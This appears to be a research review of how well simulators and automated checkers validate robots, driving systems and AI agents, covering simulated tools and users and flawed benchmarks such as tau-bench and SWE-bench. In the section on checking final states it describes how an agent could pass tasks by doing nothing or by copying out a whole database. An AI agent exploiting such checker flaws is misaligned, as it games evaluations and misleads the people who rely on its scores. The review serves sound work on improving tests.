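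A simulator that matches real-world results for one set of policies may not do so for newer ones. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a later policy, Open-π0, that did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink but often succeeded on the real robot. A developer who relied on the simulator would have rejected a policy that worked. As an alternative to simulation for some tasks, *AutoEval* automates the real trials, which cut the time human evaluators spend on them by more than 99%.

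The strength of the evidence also varies by task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated results with trials from RoboArena, a project in which people run policies on real robots. For picking up objects, the Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman correlation 0.98, based on 752 real tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

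Jangir and colleagues tested six robot policies in 100 reconstructed scenes and hundreds of altered versions. Gemini scored the robots' progress, and people watched pairs of videos and chose the better run more than 8,500 times. The policies did worse in scenes unlike their training data and when the researchers changed the backgrounds or moved the objects, but their ranking changed little. This doesn't prove that the ranking is right in the real world, since all the simulated scenes come from the same reconstruction program and may share its errors.

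The human choices also don't measure how often a policy succeeds. Jangir and colleagues used them to rank the policies with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each policy a strength $\theta$. The chance that people prefer policy $i$ to policy $j$ is then $\theta_i/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$, so a policy three times as strong as another wins 75% of their comparisons, even if both fail nearly every time.

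In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed research in a fast-growing area: programs that AI systems write to control machines such as robots. They found that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works in reality.

### Results from driving

Because self-driving systems seldom fail, success rates are a slow way to check a driving simulator. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, proposes comparing the car's path instead. Urtasun heads Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks. Waabi rebuilds a real drive in its simulator, lets the same software drive it again and measures how far the two paths diverge. The company claims a realism score of 99.7%, which it defines as

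$$(1-\text{average relative distance})\times100 .$$

Urtasun argues that matching real scenarios one by one is a stricter check than comparing overall statistics. A truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and in reality, but for different reasons. In simulation it might falsely detect pedestrians in a crowd, while in reality it might falsely detect scraps of tyre on a highway. The statistics would match, but engineers would look for the wrong fault.

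The score is hard to interpret because Waabi doesn't explain what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a 0.3% error over 500 metres is 1.5 metres, enough to put a truck across a lane marking. Waabi's published examples are ordinary lane changes, exits and merges. A company can't safely stage real crashes to see whether the simulator reproduces them, so a high score on ordinary traffic leaves the most important cases unchecked.

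Stocco reports an experiment with Lambertenghi and Valdez that separated two sources of error, the images a car sees and the way it moves. They tested driving systems on a small vehicle in four settings:

- In the software-only test, both the sensor readings and the car's movements were simulated.
- In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car moved while its driving system received simulated sensor readings.
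- In the mixed-reality test, a real car moved and its driving system received a mixture of real and simulated readings.
- In the real test, both the readings and the movements were real.

The mixed-reality test came closest to real behaviour. Using a real vehicle removed the errors in movement, but the simulated images caused more of the failures. End-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns images into steering, tended to fail in the software-only test and succeed in reality. The opposite was true of modular systems, which have separate programs for seeing, planning and steering.

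No single correction would therefore make the simulator accurate for both designs. A developer might rank several end-to-end systems correctly and still choose wrongly between an end-to-end system and a modular one. The simulator's errors on the modular system are more dangerous because it passes the system in tests that the system would fail in the real world.

Making images look more realistic may not solve this. In an earlier study, Lambertenghi and Stocco used neural networks to make simulated images resemble real ones, then compared standard measures of image quality with the behaviour of the systems that used the images. Measures that score one image at a time had weak or negligible correlations with that behaviour, and several correlations were in the opposite direction to what would be expected. Measures that compare whole sets of images did better, but the best one for lane keeping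 was not the best for detecting vehicles.

### Simulated images for object detectors

Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, studied image errors without any driving. Working at the Dutch research institute TNO, they tested a small and a large version of YOLOv8, a program that finds objects in pictures. They rebuilt a road junction in Eindhoven in a game engine and compared 240 labelled real frames with 4,000 simulated ones, in daylight and at night, dry and in rain. Their score is the share of detections that were correct, averaged over vehicle types:

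| | Day, dry | Day, rain | Night, dry | Night, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector, real | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Small detector, simulated | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Large detector, real | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Large detector, simulated | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

On dry roads, darkness lowered the large detector's score by 3 points in reality and 17 in simulation. Rain at night lowered it by another 15 points in reality but did not lower it in simulation. The real and simulated scores for a rainy night were close, at 0.61 and 0.59, only because the simulator overstated the effect of darkness by about as much as it understated the effect of rain. An engineer who relied on the simulated scores would try to improve the detector's night vision, when the real problem was rain at night.

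Some of the differences came from the labels rather than the images. Fokkinga and colleagues also used KITTI, a set of videos recorded from a car in Karlsruhe, and a published virtual copy of five of its scenes. In a crowded street scene, the real frames had 2,898 labelled vehicles and the virtual ones had 5,327. People had left many partly hidden cars unlabelled in the real frames, so when a detector found those cars, they counted as false alarms. The simulator labelled cars automatically, including some that a person could hardly see, and the detector's score fell when it missed them. In another scene, the real and virtual frames had the same number of labels, but the virtual copy left out some of the real cars.

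The researchers also looked for a way to validate simulated images without labelled real ones. They examined how the detector's confidence changed with a vehicle's distance, which requires no labels. The patterns mostly differed between real and simulated images, even in some scenes where the scores were similar. They concluded that nobody has yet found a method that needs no real data.

### Whether a second simulator helps

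Stocco and his co-workers tested whether two general-purpose driving simulators, which they call digital siblings, could together stand in for a digital twin, a simulator built to match a particular car. They generated tests in each sibling, ran them in the other as well, and compared the combined results with the twin's. For each of three driving models, the combined results correlated more strongly with the twin's than those from a single sibling did, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.94 compared with 0.39 to 0.79. But the twin is itself a simulator, so these correlations don't measure agreement with the real car.

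The benefit of a second simulator also depends on how testers combine the results. Suppose each simulator reproduces 80% of real failures, gives a false alarm in 20% of harmless scenarios and makes its errors independently of the other. If testers count only failures that occur in both, false alarms drop to 4%, but they miss 36% of the real failures. If they count a failure in either one, they miss only 4%, but false alarms rise to 36%. Engineers with limited time to investigate faults may prefer the stricter rule, but someone deciding whether to release a car should worry more about the failures that rule misses.

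Using a second simulator helps less if both share an error, such as the wrong mass for a can. Li and colleagues repeated some of the SIMPLER tests in a second physics engine and again found good agreement with reality, which suggests that the choice of engine matters little for rigid objects.

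## Simulated software and simulated users for AI agents

A test for a software agent can often run the same program that the agent will use at work, whereas a physics engine can only approximate a real grip. If developers can't get the program, they have to simulate it. They usually simulate customers too if the agent will deal with them.

### Real programs, copies and generated replies

In these tests, the agent sends a command, such as a mouse click or a request to look up an order. The environment returns a result, which the agent uses to choose its next command. Developers produce these results in three ways.

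Developers put software they can install into a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and little or no access to the outside, or into a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer. OSWorld tests agents on complete operating systems in virtual machines. The tester restores the same saved files before every run, so if an agent deletes the wrong folder, the next run isn't affected. An agent that writes faulty code gets the same error message as it would at work. The test still lacks much of what an agent would encounter in an office, such as colleagues who edit the same files, years of untidy data and outside services that go down.

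An airline is unlikely to let testers use its booking system, so programmers write a small imitation. *τ-bench* imitates a shop's database and tools, and WebArena, a test for web-browsing agents, runs its own websites. These imitations make tests repeatable, but they do only what their programmers wrote. A real shop might hold large refunds for review, for example, but the copy won't unless its programmers knew about that rule. In *OCCUBENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that building imitations for dozens of professions takes too much work, so existing tests cover little beyond web browsing, coding, desktop programs and a few services.

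Copies can also get the rules wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares code-based copies of personal apps with the real tools. For each recorded request, it infers what state the real tool was in beforehand and puts the copy in the same state, so that any difference must come from the copy's logic. A plain baseline reached an F1 score of only 53.3%. The score falls when a copy accepts requests that the real tool rejects, or the reverse. Most of the baseline's errors were rejections of valid requests, because it enforced restrictions that the real tools don't have.

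ToolEmu (2023) introduced a method that takes less work because the tools don't have to be programmed. A language model reads a description of each tool and makes up the tool's replies. If the agent looks up an order, the model writes a plausible order record.

| | Cost of a new setting | Repeatability | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real program in a container | Installing and configuring it, if the owner allows this | Same starting state and usually the same responses | Missing colleagues, live data and outside services |
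| Hand-written copy | Programming each function | Same starting state and usually the same responses | Missing functions and wrong rules |
| Replies from a language model | Writing a description, then paying for every reply | Replies vary between runs and between models | Invented facts, forgotten facts and invented rules |

### OccuBench

Hu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, used generated replies to test agents on 100 kinds of professional work, including emergency triage, customs processing and fish farming.

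The simulator takes the agent's latest tool request, the current state of the simulated workplace and a written configuration, and produces the tool's reply and the next state. The configuration contains the simulation's rules, a list of tools, the starting state and notes on how the state should change, for example that a hotel has fewer free rooms after each booking. Later states are not stored, so the language model has to work out the current state from the conversation each time it writes a reply.

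Google's Gemini 3 Flash helped create the tasks and acted as the simulator. The researchers had an agent attempt each task several times, with and without a sample solution, and discarded tasks that it always or never completed. This left 382 tasks, which take an average of 16 tool requests each. An automated judge checks each run against a list of criteria. Of the 15 models tested, GPT-5.2 did best, completing 79.6% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, with 53.4%.

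Generated replies also make robustness easy to test, because a tester can add faults by changing the simulator's instructions. Without faults, nine agents completed an average of 67.5% of tasks. The average fell to 62.6% with visible errors, such as a tool timing out, and to 53.4% with silent faults, such as a list missing most of its entries. All the faults were temporary, so an agent could recover by repeating the request, but only if it noticed the fault.

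To find out how much the results depended on the simulator, Hu and colleagues retested eight agents with other models writing the replies. The average completion rate was 67.9% with Gemini 3 Flash, 63.4% with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was by far the worst simulator, although it was the best agent under all three. Some of the drop may have come from the choice of tasks, since the researchers had kept only those that an agent could complete with Gemini. But Qwen had the same disadvantage and lowered the average by only 4.5 points.

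### A return refused under an invented rule

One OccuBench task asks the agent to process the return of a battery-powered product with a cracked casing. It has to complete a safety check and authorise the return. Claude Opus 4.6 took the same three steps with two simulators:

1. It looked up the order. Both simulators gave a delivery date of 10 November 2023 and a return window of 30 days.
2. It submitted the safety check. Both simulators classed the product as a damaged lithium battery and allowed its transport.
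3. It requested authorisation. Gemini approved the return, but GPT-5.2 replied that the return window had expired.

GPT-5.2 had compared the delivery date with a date in 2026, a check that was not in the task's specification, and the agent failed even though it had done what the task required. The agent had asked for different refunds in the two runs, \$899.99 and \$499.99, but the error message was only about the return window.

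A real shop might well refuse a return two years late, so GPT-5.2's reply may have been more realistic than Gemini's. It was still a failure of verification, because the simulator departed from its specification. The test can't give a correct verdict if the simulator and the judge apply different rules.

Hu and colleagues give two more examples of simulator failure, but the agent contributed to the result in both. In the triage task, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and the agent moved a patient into one of them, although its instructions were to use the room that another patient had just left. In the other task, the agent had to pass an urgent ticket to a database specialist, and GPT-5.2 left the specialist out of a staff list. Hu and colleagues count this as an omission by the simulator, but the agent had requested only staff at level 3 or above, and the specialist was at level 2. When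 Gemini was the simulator, the agent had requested staff at level 2 or above.

The Gemini and Qwen simulators ranked the eight agents similarly, putting 24 of the 28 pairs in the same order. Hu and colleagues conclude that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings, and say that the four disagreements involved mid-ranked agents with small gaps between them. But one of the four was between Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, and with the Gemini simulator MiniMax came last, ten points behind Kimi.

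With GPT-5.2 as the simulator, the completion rates put 21 of the 28 pairs in the same order as Gemini's, with one more pair tied. GPT-5.2 agreed on that many pairs even though it cut the success rate by more than half, so agreement on 24 is weak evidence that a simulator is sound. The comparison also involved no real hospital or customs office. Caban makes a similar point about judges, who can all agree on a simulation even when it is distorted.

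Developers can reduce these errors by keeping a written record of the simulation's state. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a separate model updates this record, and the simulated tools base their replies on it. The rate of invented tool output was 1.33%, but it rose to 3.61% when a weaker model kept the record, and it also rose substantially when the researchers left facts out of the scenario. Even low error rates matter in long tasks. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a task with 16 replies has a 15% chance of at least one error. *EnvSimBench* (2026) therefore tests the simulator itself, checking each step against an answer that a program has computed.

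### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated customer has no exact specification to match, because people behave in many different ways. Zhou and colleagues, who had 451 people take the customer's place in 165 *τ-bench* tasks, used these conversations to assess 31 user simulators. Their User-Sim Index averages six parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Communication style includes the length of messages and how often they contain polite words.
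- Information pattern covers how much the user says early on and how many identifiers, such as email addresses and long reference numbers, each message contains.
- Clarification covers how often the user expresses doubt, asks questions or challenges the agent.
- Error reaction covers signs of emotion, accusations and changes of approach.
- Outcome calibration compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers at five levels of difficulty.
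- Evaluative alignment compares the ratings that the simulator and the human customers give the agent.

The first four parts, $D_1$ to $D_4$, are averages of several measures. Each measure compares the simulator's value $M$ with the human value $H$:

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The whole index is

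$$\text{USI}=\tfrac16\big[D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+100(1-\text{MAE})\big],$$

where ECE is the average gap in success rates and MAE is the average gap in ratings.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Zhou and colleagues also compared separate groups of participants with one another, which gave a score of 92.7 for people. Communication style accounts for about 42% of the difference between the two scores, and outcome calibration for only about 4%. The style measures include how often a user types a dash, so a tester who wants to predict success rates should look at outcome calibration separately. Zhou and colleagues also advise against relying on the total score.

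The conversations show how the simulators make the agent's job easier. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. Asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. In general, people varied much more in how they wrote, and 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

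Simulated customers also put up with more than human ones do. When the agent brought up the wrong flight reservation, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. In the same task with GPT-4o as the customer, the agent told it that one of its reservations was for a different trip. GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

Researchers have also trained models to act as users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants do worse with models trained on real users' messages, and attributes this to the models' greater realism. Zhou and colleagues tested four specially trained simulators, and agents succeeded less often with them than with people. But those simulators scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index, and one sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues think the simulators struggled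 to follow complicated instructions. A lower success rate is therefore not enough to show that a simulator is realistic.

Better instructions may not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% in people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

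### Which people the simulation matches

A simulator may match one group of people better than another. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The Americans were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. Participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person tried four of the 18 shop tasks.

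By design, the agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so the simulation overestimated its success with AAVE speakers by 10.6 points. The simulation's average error per difficulty level was 15.1 points for the Americans as a whole, 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English, and 20.3 for AAVE speakers.

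The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% compared with 33.4%, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study also can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between its Black and white participants. Among the younger participants, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

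Changing the simulator's instructions reduced the error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, the average error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using Kenyan names and Nairobi increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

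The reasons for failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Most of the failures with people came from users who misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might never learn how badly it handles confused customers.

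The success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs that varied by about 3.5 points, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller or larger than nine points.

### Following the script

A user simulator can also fail by ignoring its instructions, even if it resembles a real person. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures only this kind of failure. It uses newer versions of *τ-bench*, which again give the simulated user a private script. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each script into a few pass-or-fail criteria and then graded the conversations. A simulator's score is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion.

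Jain and Sandhu tested seven simulators on 375 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.5. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the shop tasks alone.

In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user broke from its script. In one, the simulated user was playing a customer who was supposed to change a setting on a simulated phone. It wrote that it was turning off Airplane Mode but never did, and the agent passed anyway.

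The simulators' most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it, which their instructions forbid. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool request when this happened, so a test meant to check whether the agent can gather information had become easier. A tester would hardly notice this from the scores, because the agent's success rate changed by only about four points on average. Simulators seldom abandoned or changed the user's goal, but when they did, the agent's success rate fell by about 52 points.

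A simulated user can follow its script perfectly and still behave nothing like a real customer, for instance by never getting impatient. Conversely, a real caller might well give a name and phone number before being asked, which would count as a breach. Jain and Sandhu present their score as a complement to comparisons with people. The score also depends on a language model's judgement. In 23 of 54 telecoms conversations where the simulated user skipped an action that the task required, Claude judged that the user had met every criterion.

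### Simulated users that approve bad work

Testing an agent that builds things for people requires a simulated user that can recognise bad work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user that asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced both image files, while another produced only text prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

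To find out whether existing checks catch such failures, this second Zhou group deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, such as telling it to approve broken work, favour a particular agent or pursue a different goal. Two of three earlier sets of checks caught six of the ten faults, and the other caught five. Simulators told to approve broken work even received higher combined scores from these checks than normal ones did.

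The group's own checks caught all ten faults, which is less impressive than it sounds, because the same researchers chose the faults and counted one as caught if any of several measures fell. One fault also raised some of the scores. The normal simulator talked for longer than real users do, so cutting its conversations short made it score as more realistic on the measures of typical user behaviour.

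### The case for simulated users

The main argument for simulated users is that they are fast, cheap and available whenever the agent changes. In Jain and Sandhu's study, the simulator Gemma-31B cost less than two cents per conversation, not counting the agent's costs. At that price, all 375 tasks cost under \$7. People would need nearly 60 hours for the same number of tasks at the pace Seshadri and colleagues expected of their participants.

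Despite the faults they found, Zhou and colleagues recommend simulators for quick experiments and broad comparisons between agents. They suggest that people then repeat a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from every domain, and that the tester report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues provide some evidence on whether simulators rank agents as real users do. They compared six simulators with real users, using 351 real work sessions and nine agents. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$ (unrelated to *τ-bench*), which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The simulator with the highest agreement reached 0.67, ordering about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents as real users did. The simulator with the best overall score for realism and usefulness reached only 0.44, or about 26 pairs, while guessing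 would get 18 right on average. The real users' ranking was itself indirect, because it came from a language model's reading of their messages rather than from the users' own ratings.

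## How a simulated test decides that a system passed

A test can give the wrong result even when the simulator responds correctly at every step, because the check for whether the system passed can be wrong. Usually, a program checks the final state or runs tests on the system's work. Some developers instead monitor the whole run, using fixed rules or a language model to evaluate it.

### Checking the final state

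When a run ends, a program compares the environment with the state that a successful run should have left. *τ-bench* does this with its shop and airline databases. The check is quick and gives the same answer every time. But it does not cover how the agent reached the final state, and it fails good work that ends in an acceptable result the developers did not think of.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular tests of AI agents. It checked whether an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the skill the task should measure (task validity), and whether a pass means the agent succeeded (outcome validity). Seven of the tests had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

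In this audit, an agent that did nothing passed the 38% of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks that call for a refusal, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. Doing nothing would also pass 6% of the retail tasks. In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the program checks the agent's reply for certain text, so an agent could pass by copying out the whole database. The desktop test OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated one agent. In its section on the Chrome browser, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks, which lowered the agent's score by 28 points.

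*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examines what *τ-bench*'s check leaves out. Three agents attempted each task four times, and GPT-5 then read the conversations for violations such as breaking the company's policy, misstating it or inventing a price. Between 27% and 78% of the successes the benchmark reported contained at least one violation. The figures don't weight violations by severity, so failing to answer a customer's question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents, so it judged its own work, though the researchers examined 131 cases by hand.

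The rules for a pass can also change while the test keeps its name. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents this for τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*. In the October 2025 release, a program alone scored the 114 retail tasks. Since the March 2026 release, a language model has also checked written statements about the run for 40 of those tasks. That release also changed some tasks but kept their identifiers, so scores from the two releases can't be compared.

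### Running tests on the agent's work

If the agent writes software, a program can check it by running it. In SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, the agent gets a bug report from an open-source project and has to fix the bug. SWE-bench then runs tests that failed before the project's developers fixed the bug, and tests that check whether everything else still works. The agent never sees these tests. The developers wrote them to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works may fail, and an incomplete one may pass.

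Software engineers had already screened the 500 problems in a version called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of them, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In 18.8%, they tested for features missing from the description. At least 16.4% of the full set is therefore seriously flawed, and the share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

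OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two.

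A system can pass broken tasks as well as fail them. The best result on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, the model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of its solutions to those tasks may be correct ones that happened to suit the tests. Others may be incomplete, because for 9.4% of the tasks the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little.

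A model may also have learned the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. An over-strict test therefore favours models that were trained on the original fix.

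Audits that look only at failures find only the errors that make scores too low. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five tests in which agents operate websites and desktop programs. The checker had rejected a valid result in 16 cases and the task was broken in 7, so 15.3% of the failures were scored wrongly. Correcting a score for these errors alone would raise it, even if the same checkers had also passed a lot of bad work. OpenAI's choice of problems that o3 often failed has the same bias.

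### Rules and judges for the whole run

A program can check every step of a run against written rules, so it could catch an agent that books a return before the customer confirms it. But it can check only the rules that somebody has written, and some rules are hard to express in code, such as one that the agent must never mislead a customer.

Language models can apply such rules and accept results that no developer foresaw, but their mistakes are harder to predict. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks that had no answer. A language model may also see less than a program does. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares the verdicts of a program and a language model with those of people on 120 computer tasks. The program, which directly inspected the applications, agreed with people on 113 tasks, while the language model agreed on 95. In tasks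 that used a terminal, the model saw only a small part of the text and had to guess the rest.

The result also depends on the judge. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), people reviewed 100 runs and marked 56 as failures. Of the four language models tested as judges, the strictest passed 2 of those 56, while another passed 10. The developers chose the strictest judge because they preferred a score that was too low to one that was too high.

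Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports 77.6% agreement between a set of rules and a language model on whether agents' answers were supported by what their tools had returned. The rules approved 20.9% of the answers and the model approved 6.4%. If each had chosen its answers at random, they would still have agreed on

$$p_e = 0.209\times0.064 + 0.791\times0.936 \approx 0.754$$

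of them, mainly because both rejected most answers. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two achieved:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.776-0.754}{1-0.754}\approx0.09.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same percentages imply that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both checks, so the rules rejected more than half of the answers that the model approved. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing agents, and 26 of them reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

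Human judgments can also be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert reviewed 30 apparent successes from an earlier collection of web-browsing runs and found that eight were failures. Human labels also matched automated verdicts less closely on whether an agent had worked properly than on whether it had reached the right result.

### Four meanings of success in a smart home

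All these checks rely on records inside a computer. When an agent switches on a real lamp, the record may not match the lamp's actual state. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a pass in a simulator holds up in a real home. It compared matching trials in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a home with ordinary smart lights controlled by a program called Home Assistant.

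In the main trials, a fixed plan issued the commands instead of an AI agent, so an agent's choices could not affect the results. It switched a light on or off, waited for a set time, which could be as short as 0.05 seconds, and checked the outcome. Success could mean any of four things:

- Command completed: the light's reported state had already changed when the command returned as finished.
- State reported: after the set time, the software listed the light as on or off, as requested.
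- Effect observed: after the set time, a camera recorded the light as on or off, as requested.
- Effect settled: the light was in the requested state once it had had time to finish changing.

The researchers accepted the camera's evidence only after checking that it could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one. They took five frames in each condition and compared the median brightness. The difference had to be at least 10 on the brightness scale and at least 20 times the typical variation between frames. If several lights were in view, the part of the image showing each light had to respond less than half as strongly to the other lights as to its own. The camera failed these checks in two early sessions, once at dusk and once at midday. A trial without a camera that had passed received no verdict on the observed effect, so missing evidence could not count as agreement.

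### Verdict fidelity and false clearance risk

Zhan and colleagues summarise paired verdicts with two probabilities. Let $V_Q$ be the simulator's verdict on a scenario and $V_T$ the verdict in the real home. Verdict fidelity is the chance that they match:

$$\text{VF}=\Pr[V_Q=V_T].$$

False clearance risk is the chance of a real failure when the simulator has given a pass:

$$\text{FCR}=\Pr[V_T=\text{fail}\mid V_Q=\text{pass}].$$

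Suppose a company runs 200 scenarios in both settings:

| | Passed in reality | Failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 150 | 10 |
| Failed in simulation | 20 | 20 |

The simulated and real verdicts match in 170 of the 200 scenarios, so the verdict fidelity is 85%. Of the 160 simulated passes, 10 failed in reality, so the false clearance risk is 6.25%. A simulator that passed every scenario would also have a verdict fidelity of 85%, because 170 scenarios passed in reality, but its false clearance risk would be 30 out of 200, or 15%. Someone deciding whether to release a product needs to know the false clearance risk more than the verdict fidelity.

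SimuHome did pass everything. It cleared all 240 light trials under each meaning of success, and the real home gave these results:

| Meaning of success | Real failures in 240 trials | Verdict fidelity | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command completed | 240 | 0% | 100% |
| State reported | 20 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Effect observed | 42 | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| Effect settled | 0 | 100% | 0% |

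The 42 failures the camera recorded were brief and occurred only when the plan switched a light off and checked it within a quarter of a second, before the lamp had gone dark. Every light ended up in the right state. A tester could therefore report a false clearance risk of anything from 0 to 100% for the same 240 trials by defining success differently. The 17.5% also depends on the mix of waiting times, and would have been lower with more long waits. The zero is uncertain too, because under the $3/n$ rule it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.25% in this home.

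The right meaning depends on the claim. Someone leaving the house needs the lights to go off, and a quarter of a second makes no difference to them. But an agent that checks a device and immediately acts on the answer depends on the reported state, which can stay wrong for much longer. When someone switched on a television in the same home by other means, the software kept listing it as off, for about 160 seconds or more in the two cases with clear timings.

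The pattern was similar when an AI agent chose the actions. In 32 trials with an agent that planned its steps in advance, every check again passed in the simulator. In the real home, the check for completion failed 32 times, the one for reported state 4 times, the one for observed effect 12 times and the one for settled effect never.

The failures were regular enough to predict. Zhan and colleagues calculated failure rates from earlier trials, separately for each meaning of success and each kind of action. They fixed these rates as forecasts, then tested them on a new arrangement in which opening or closing a door triggered a lamp. The forecasts were more accurate in all eleven sessions than ones that ignored the meaning of success. But a simple table of how quickly each device had responded in the past was more accurate than the forecasts in seven of the last eight sessions, when the lighting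 was controlled. This part of the study did not test forecasts of SimuHome's errors, because its passes came from the home's own software running virtual devices.

### A second simulator with the same errors

Zhan and colleagues also compared a second simulator, S5-HES, with 160 of the recorded light trials. Its clock advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not produce a pass or fail result for the reported state or the observed effect in the 40 trials with a 0.05-second wait. The two simulators agreed wherever both produced a result. Both passed 21 trials in which the camera had recorded a failure, so the second simulator exposed none of the first one's errors.

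A tester who required a pass from both could easily miss this, because the figures seem to improve. The false clearance risk falls from 18.8% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120) for the observed effect, and from 12.5% (20 of 160) to zero for the reported state. Both rates fall because the count excludes the 40 trials on which S5-HES gave no verdict, not because any failure was detected. Those 40 trials include all 20 failures of the reported state. Zhan and colleagues therefore publish the number of trials without a verdict next to each rate.

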